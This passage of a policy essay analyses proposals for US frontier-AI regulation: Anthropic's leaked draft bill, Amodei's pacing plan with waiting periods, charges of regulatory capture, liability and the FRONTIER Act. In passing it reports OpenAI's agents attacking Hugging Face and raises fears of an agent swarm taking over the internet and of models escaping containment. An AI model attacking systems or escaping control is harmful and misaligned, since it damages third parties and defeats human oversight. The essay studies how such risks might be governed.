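Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft tells the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. The omission matters less than it seems to, because the department must first prove a risk of catastrophe, and a judge is unlikely to forget that risk when weighing the harm of a block. Still, judges deciding ordinary injunctions weigh the harm on both sides, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for the draft to list only one.

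The draft, though strict, might not have stopped the June order. It bars any agency or official other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model, but the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft by saying it "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If he is right, Lutnick could have ignored the court procedure and sent the same letter the day after the bill became law. Similarly, in the Pentagon dispute, Pete Hegseth used two statutes, lost under the stricter one, and still kept Claude out of his department under the looser one.

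To close this gap, Congress would have to require any order that takes a model away from Americans to go through the new procedure, whichever law the official cites. Export law could still govern actual exports.

### Mowshowitz's objections and Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's reply to the critics and answers it point by point. Cimino wants courts to act quickly when a model needs to be blocked in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. But he thinks halting a model is a substantial enough power that officials should have to meet "a meaningful standard" to use it. He accepts that the standard can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

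Mowshowitz rejects the comparison. He says workplace accidents are an ordinary kind of danger, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so officials should take the model down first and argue about it later. Even workplace law comes close to this, he adds, because the Labor Secretary can get a court order against an imminent danger without notifying the employer. (Such an order lasts at most five days.) He also notes that officials can already take models down first, as they did with Fable 5, but only in "a terrible ad hoc fashion". He thinks a formal power that a company could quickly challenge would be better for everyone, including Anthropic.

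The draft and Mowshowitz's plan differ mainly on who has to wait while the court decides. The draft makes the public wait by leaving the model on sale, while Mowshowitz would keep it off the market and make the developer and its customers wait. Anthropic's June framework proposed a sensible compromise, a provisional block that lapses unless a court upholds it. Under that rule Lutnick could have stopped Fable 5 on Friday evening, and a judge would have seen Amazon's report soon afterwards.

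Cimino says the draft's threshold figures come from existing California law and that it is probably time to revisit them. But California uses them to decide which risks a developer must plan for and report. The draft adds the word "imminent" and uses them to decide when anyone may stop a model. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and did very little economic damage when they attacked Hugging Face in July, as Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Under his company's draft, a court could not have blocked the model behind the July attack unless officials proved that something far worse was about to happen.

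### What Anthropic said in public

If Anthropic asks for strong rules in public and weaker ones in private, its critics are right that it wants regulation on its own terms. In the table, the draft appears between the June framework and the essay Amodei published on 30 November.

| | Public framework, June | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A court at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a "well-defined administrative process" |
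| Who vouches for private evaluators | Possibly an agency, through licences or ratings | The evaluators themselves | Government agencies, through licences |
| Whether an agency can update the rules | Yes, with safeguards | Not the standards for evaluators or for safe models | It could lengthen a waiting period |
| State safety laws | Federal law overrides them narrowly, and only if it is strong enough | Federal law overrides those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Federal law is "a floor rather than a ceiling" |

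The draft's approach to blocking is one of the options in the framework, though the one hardest on officials. Anthropic's choice isn't surprising after the year it had had. Hashim attributes the draft to a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" that is now protecting itself.

The gaps on evaluators and state law are harder to excuse. In June, Anthropic suggested licensing evaluators, rating them or assigning them at random, so that developers couldn't shop for lenient ones. The draft has no licences or standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that auditors will compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

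The framework also said that Congress should override state law only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds" the strongest measures it proposed. The draft set no standards for evaluators, so by Anthropic's own test it should have left state law alone. Instead it would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI and left Congress as the only body that could tighten the rules.

Cimino said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut a model down. He also said that congressional offices had wanted to see how the framework might look as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like. Mowshowitz replies that people who circulate a bill are telling Congress what they are asking for. He has the stronger argument, because negotiators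 usually open by asking for more than they expect to get, but Anthropic opened by asking for less oversight of itself than it had publicly said was necessary.

Hashim does say the draft improves on the main bill before Congress in some ways, including better provisions on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have had no reason to write those provisions.

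By the end of November Amodei had moved back towards the public position and, on state law, somewhat beyond it. The draft improved because somebody leaked it, whether the backlash pushed him or he had preferred this position all along.

### The November plan

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that some of the second would need government support.

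*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns this into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the detail. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, well before they sold it. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases if the risk to the public was "unacceptable".

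The power to stop training runs goes far beyond what Lutnick did in June, and its use would be harder for the public to monitor. When Fable 5 went offline, hundreds of millions of users noticed, and reporters had the story within hours. If an official stopped a training run, only a few hundred people might know, and both sides might prefer to keep quiet. Amodei wants a process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The agency would at least have to announce each block and publish a summary of its reasons, because there would be no customers to complain. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he supports the power anyway because the alternative is to trust the companies.

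The speed limit depends less on judgment. AI models already help build their successors, and if each model speeds up work on the next, progress could outpace anyone's ability to check it. Amodei proposes that a developer that produces a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Its researchers could keep working with older models during that time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

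Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because the older models are only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain from pacing, though he may expect the rest to come from his other principles.

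A waiting period is a good way to hold both officials and companies to account, because anyone can check whether 60 days have passed. But somebody has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and Amodei would let the agency lengthen the period "substantially". An official who disliked one company could hold back its models for a year and let a rival release its own after 60 days. Congress could prevent this by setting a maximum period, or by making any extension apply to every developer whose models reach the same score on a published test.

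### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks has made much the same charge against Anthropic several times since October 2025, soon after the company backed California's disclosure law. In September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down together, he told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Axios reports that he also called the November plan "regulatory capture".

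These proposals differ so much that the charge can't be equally good against all of them. The worry behind it is respectable, however. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938. To find out whether a rule for AI would work like that, it helps to look at what the rule does and forget who proposed it. Four features count against capture:

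1. The rule costs the company that proposed it at least as much as it costs rivals. A waiting period does this if the law compares each new model with the best in the industry, because the leader has to hold back while others catch up. If the law compares the model with the company's own last one, everybody waits and the leader keeps its lead.
2. The company can't choose a lenient examiner. The October draft does badly here.
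3. An agency can tighten the rule without the company's agreement. The October draft does badly here too, and the November plan does better.
4. The company gets little of value in return, such as relief from state laws, lawsuits or antitrust rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June framework specified preemption "far more fully" than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which the system would depend.

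The October draft therefore gives Sacks a much better case than the disclosure law he complained about in 2025.

Capture also requires an official who can do favours, so the published standards and equal treatment that Anthropic wants as protection from hostile officials would also protect the public from friendly ones. An official who has to apply the same test to every company can't easily ruin one or excuse another. But the tightest limits aren't necessarily best. If officials have to prove an imminent catastrophe before they can do anything, a company no longer needs friends in government, because no official can act against it. Legislators should set strict rules for how officials decide, while leaving them more room to act.

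### Slowing down voluntarily and paying for the damage

Sacks wants AI companies to slow down on their own if they are worried, and would leave the rest to product liability and market pressure. Constantin quotes him telling the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it".

Antitrust law tends to forbid competitors from agreeing not to build a product. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a society of engineers' rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers said that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for restricting competition. The companies' lawyers are right to worry about that case. The Justice Department will review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it intends to sue, so Sacks could answer that the companies don't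 need a new law. But they would then depend on the goodwill of officials, who could withdraw it later.

Critics of liability tend to overlook that it makes a developer pay for harm without giving any official power over releases. A hostile commerce secretary can't use it to suddenly shut down a product, because someone has to be hurt first and then convince a court. Of the options on offer, it is the least open to abuse by officials, although it wouldn't take away the export powers they already have.

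Constantin reports that from 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim will have to show a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the maker was careless. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends, but Europe has not chosen liability alone, because it also regulates the largest models directly through its AI Act. The new liability rules compensate individuals, not businesses, so a bank that lost money to a jailbroken model couldn't use them.

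Liability works poorly for the disasters that worry Amodei most, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk each year of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion a year, but its owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is $5 billion. If they considered only lawsuits, they would spend a tenth of what they should on prevention. For nuclear power, Congress requires both a licence and insurance, and neither alone would both help prevent accidents and help pay for the damage.

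Amodei takes a similar view of AI. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that regulation should come "in addition to" liability, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Sacks had accused the companies of demanding an approval process that "supersedes product liability". His accusation is wrong about Anthropic, which had written in its framework three months earlier that compliance should give no immunity and no presumption against liability.

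### Congress in December 2026

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of a discussion draft of 4 June that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to IAPP, the June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year to set standards and oversee private auditors, but no federal agency a veto. Critics of Anthropic's draft prefer the FRONTIER Act because it sets standards for evaluators and doesn't stop states from suspending a model.

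A law of that kind would constrain developers more than officials. It would give officials no new power to abuse, but they could still use export law against a model that frightened them, and they probably would again. Anthropic's draft includes a procedure for blocking models, but officials could apparently still bypass it by using export law.

By early December Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and Amodei was still calling his proposals "an early outline". The AI measures closest to passing were stricter export controls on chips, which the Washington Sun reported Congress was considering for its annual defence bill. Amodei supports three bills on the subject. The controls would add to the Commerce Department's powers without limiting how it uses the ones it has. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of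 the FRONTIER Act will almost certainly have to start again.
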